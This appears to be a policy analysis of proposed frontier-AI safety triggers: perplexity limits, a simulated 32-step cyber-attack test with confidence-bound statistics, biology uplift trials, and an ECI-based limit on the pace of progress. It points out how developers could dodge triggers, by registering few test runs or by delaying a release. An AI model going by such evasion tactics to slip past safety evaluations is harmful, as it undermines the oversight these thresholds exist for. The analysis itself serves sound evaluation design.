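Perplexity measures the base model, but most of the risk comes from what developers build on it. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the metric, since step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. On thezvi's reading of the published curve, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

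A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed almost all of that progress. It would also give a company at the limit a reason to spend more on later training, which could keep improving its models. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to capture those improvements, and a rule would need to specify whether reaching the limit on any one of them is enough to stop a developer.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes this his main objection. He says the metric can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems, and he would rather test agents' behavior in isolated environments. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

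The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the minimum on OpenAI's text were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 percent of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove 55 percent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

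The proposal still has knowledgeable supporters. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric for limits on the pace of development. A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus isn't sure it is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than computing power, because more efficient training accounts for a large part of recent progress. That is a fair point against the EU's threshold. The distilled model in the earlier example used too little computation to reach that threshold, but a perplexity limit would apply equally to it and the larger original if both predicted text equally well.

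thezvi wants every developer to publish its figures even if nobody can yet compare them across companies, because the trend within one company is already informative. He accepts that Anthropic may have to wait until the restrictions that followed its stock market listing end in mid-December. Disclosure of this kind could start at once. A shared limit needs the specification first, and since the capabilities that appear at a given loss have surprised even OpenAI, it also needs other tests to show whether the limit is in the right place.

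### A trigger for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues start instead with harm. For each kind of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They calibrate the total to an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to this total if anyone could use it through a public API. They compare this increase with a reference of $1 billion, taken from California's definition of a catastrophe, although the law applies that figure to a single incident.

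They describe most of the inputs as their own rough estimates. For one of these, the chance of completing a whole attack on a corporate network, they use 60 percent, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack. When they instead multiply estimates for the separate phases, they get 8.4 percent, so two assessors could choose defensible figures that differ by a factor of about seven.

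The proposed trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion a year in harm, 50 times the reference. If the harm model were correct, the trigger would come far too late.

The trigger uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Every run uses the same harness and the same budget of 100 million tokens, since a larger budget can turn a failure into a success. A model needs extra safeguards once its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. The table gives each published result with a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate.

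| Model | Complete attacks | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed shared trigger would have required safeguards for both models. Anterola and colleagues prefer a boundary at zero because no earlier model had completed the attack, and because they think people would argue less about zero than about a value such as 5 percent.

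### Why the confidence bound adds no protection

The rule uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard confidence bound for proportions, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the verdict, but a single success still triggers it. The trigger fires when the bound is above zero. The bound is the true success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have only a small chance of occurring, usually 2.5 percent. If the true rate were zero, no run could succeed, so even one success puts the bound above zero. The bound is 0.25 percent after one success in ten runs and 0.0025 percent after one in 1,000. Requiring 99.9 percent confidence would lower it, but never to zero.

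The rule is therefore the same as one that fires after any success, so the bound adds no protection against chance. In a narrow sense, no protection is needed, because a genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack. But a tester's chance of seeing one depends heavily on the number of runs. The table shows how often the trigger would fire.

| True rate of complete attacks | 10 runs | 40 runs | 100 runs |
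|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose developers A and B have identical models with a true rate of 5 percent. If each does ten runs, they reach opposite verdicts 48 percent of the time. If A does ten and B does 40, they disagree 57 percent of the time. The proposal requires each developer to register its number of runs in advance, which stops A from adjusting the number after seeing the results. But A and B can still register different numbers, and a developer that hopes to avoid the trigger will register as few runs as it can.

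Raising the boundary to 5 percent and keeping the lower bound wouldn't be a good fix. With ten runs, the lower bound exceeds 5 percent only after three successes, so GPT-5.5, with two, would not have needed safeguards. The burden of proof should be reversed, so that a model needs safeguards unless the upper bound on its rate is below 5 percent. This has the same effect as a guard band in favor of the public.

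Under this repair, a developer must complete 59 runs without a success to show, with a one-sided 95 percent bound, that the success rate is below 5 percent, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Any success still fires the trigger, as Anterola and colleagues wanted, but fixing the number of runs ties the trigger to a specific limit on the success rate. Requiring ten runs would also set a limit, of about 26 percent, so anyone who fixes the number of runs without discussing the limit is still choosing one implicitly.

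With 59 runs each, A and B would disagree about the model with a 5 percent rate only 9 percent of the time, nearly always because one of them missed the danger by chance. Disagreement would instead occur mostly on safer models, as with any guard band. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would trigger safeguards 45 percent of the time. Allowing one success in 93 runs keeps the 5 percent limit and reduces how often that model triggers safeguards to 24 percent. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 59 runs would cost about $30,000 and 93 runs about $47,000, which any frontier developer can afford.

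The text would also have to name the harness and require a person to check each apparent success, since one shortcut through a faulty environment could set off the trigger. Reporting the average number of steps completed would also help, because it can show improvement between models that both score zero. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, which also scored zero, averaged 16.

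Anterola and colleagues also want thresholds for other skills, including one based on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must exploit known software flaws. The best published success rate on the full set was about 20 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on a subset in OpenAI's own harness. Anterola and colleagues rightly ask for testing on the full set with a fixed configuration.

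### Why there is no number for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues looked for but did not find a test that covers the whole path from planning to an attack, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by several groups. The best models score about 52 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22 percent for human experts, but the test covers only part of the path. Estimates also can't be checked against past attacks, because sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times.

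Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts are the closest thing to a complete test. Claude Opus 4 improved the experts' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the limit of 2 that Anthropic had registered in advance. Anthropic published no confidence interval for either figure. With so few participants, the difference between 1.97 and 2 probably means very little, so a requirement with this limit would need a rule for deciding close results more than it would need extra precision.

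Anterola and colleagues sketch the rule they would prefer. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulations. The rule would be triggered if the chance of a successful attack at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations and the improvement was concentrated in the practical stages that are hardest today.

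Two parts of this sketch need clearer wording before anyone could apply it. One is the percentile condition, which literally means that at least 10 percent of the simulations show a doubling, but a hasty reader could think it requires at least 90 percent. If the simulated factors were spread evenly from 1 to 2.5, the trigger would fire on the first reading but not on the second.

The other problem is the use of a ratio. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a model that raises the chance of planning successfully from 30 to 60 percent doubles the overall chance, however hard the other stages are. Anterola and colleagues exclude gains in planning because they expect these to leave the overall chance almost unchanged while the practical stages remain hard. The absolute increase may be only from one in a million to two in a million, which is presumably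 why they don't want such gains to trigger the limit. The rule would then have to limit the absolute increase as well as the ratio. They are right not to publish a number yet, since developers would fill the gaps in the method with their own guesses.

### A limit on the rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure progress instead of harm. Their threshold is progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. A tester takes two of a company's leading models released at least three months apart, divides the gain in ECI score by the time between the releases, and compares that rate with an earlier baseline.

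The paper tests its rule on Mythos Preview, using scores read from a chart Anthropic published. Mythos scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5 about four and a half months earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two Claude models released about a year apart, is 16.4 points a year. The Mythos rate is 2.7 times that baseline, well below the rule's threshold.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues suggest fitting the baseline either to 2024 alone or to 2018 through 2024, but their example uses only those two models. Mythos would have crossed the threshold with any baseline below 8.7 points a year. A binding rule would have to set the baseline as a number. It would also have to specify the version of the index, because Anthropic calculates its scores from a different set of benchmarks than Epoch does.

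Release dates are another weak point, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a company gains 25 points in 100 days, a rate of 91 points a year against a limit of 82. If it delays the model's release by 15 days, the rate falls to 79 and the trigger doesn't fire. Using the date on which training finished would prevent this, but an auditor would need access to the company's records.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. Anterola and colleagues show that this matches Anthropic's doubling over a year if "several months" means three. Five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 extra year of progress, and twice the normal rate for a year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year.

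The equivalence doesn't hold for other combinations. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what either company's threshold requires, without setting off the common trigger. A better rule would limit the extra progress directly, for instance to one year's worth within any 12 months. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos, Anthropic's score rose by 16 points when the trend predicted 6, using about 10 of the 16.4 extra points this limit would allow. At the same pace, Anthropic would have crossed the limit after about seven months.

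The formula also omits the proposal's stated condition that a model must have caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for new risks. Omitting the condition makes the rule much easier to apply, since outsiders can observe a company's scores but not whether people or models did its research.

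Base-model loss could serve as a second measure of the rate of progress. The index reflects gains from later training but can shift with the harness and choice of benchmarks, which don't affect the loss. A rule could treat the threshold as crossed if either measure showed the acceleration. The rule would also need a baseline for the loss, and OpenAI's published series may not provide a reliable one if the tokenizer changed partway through.
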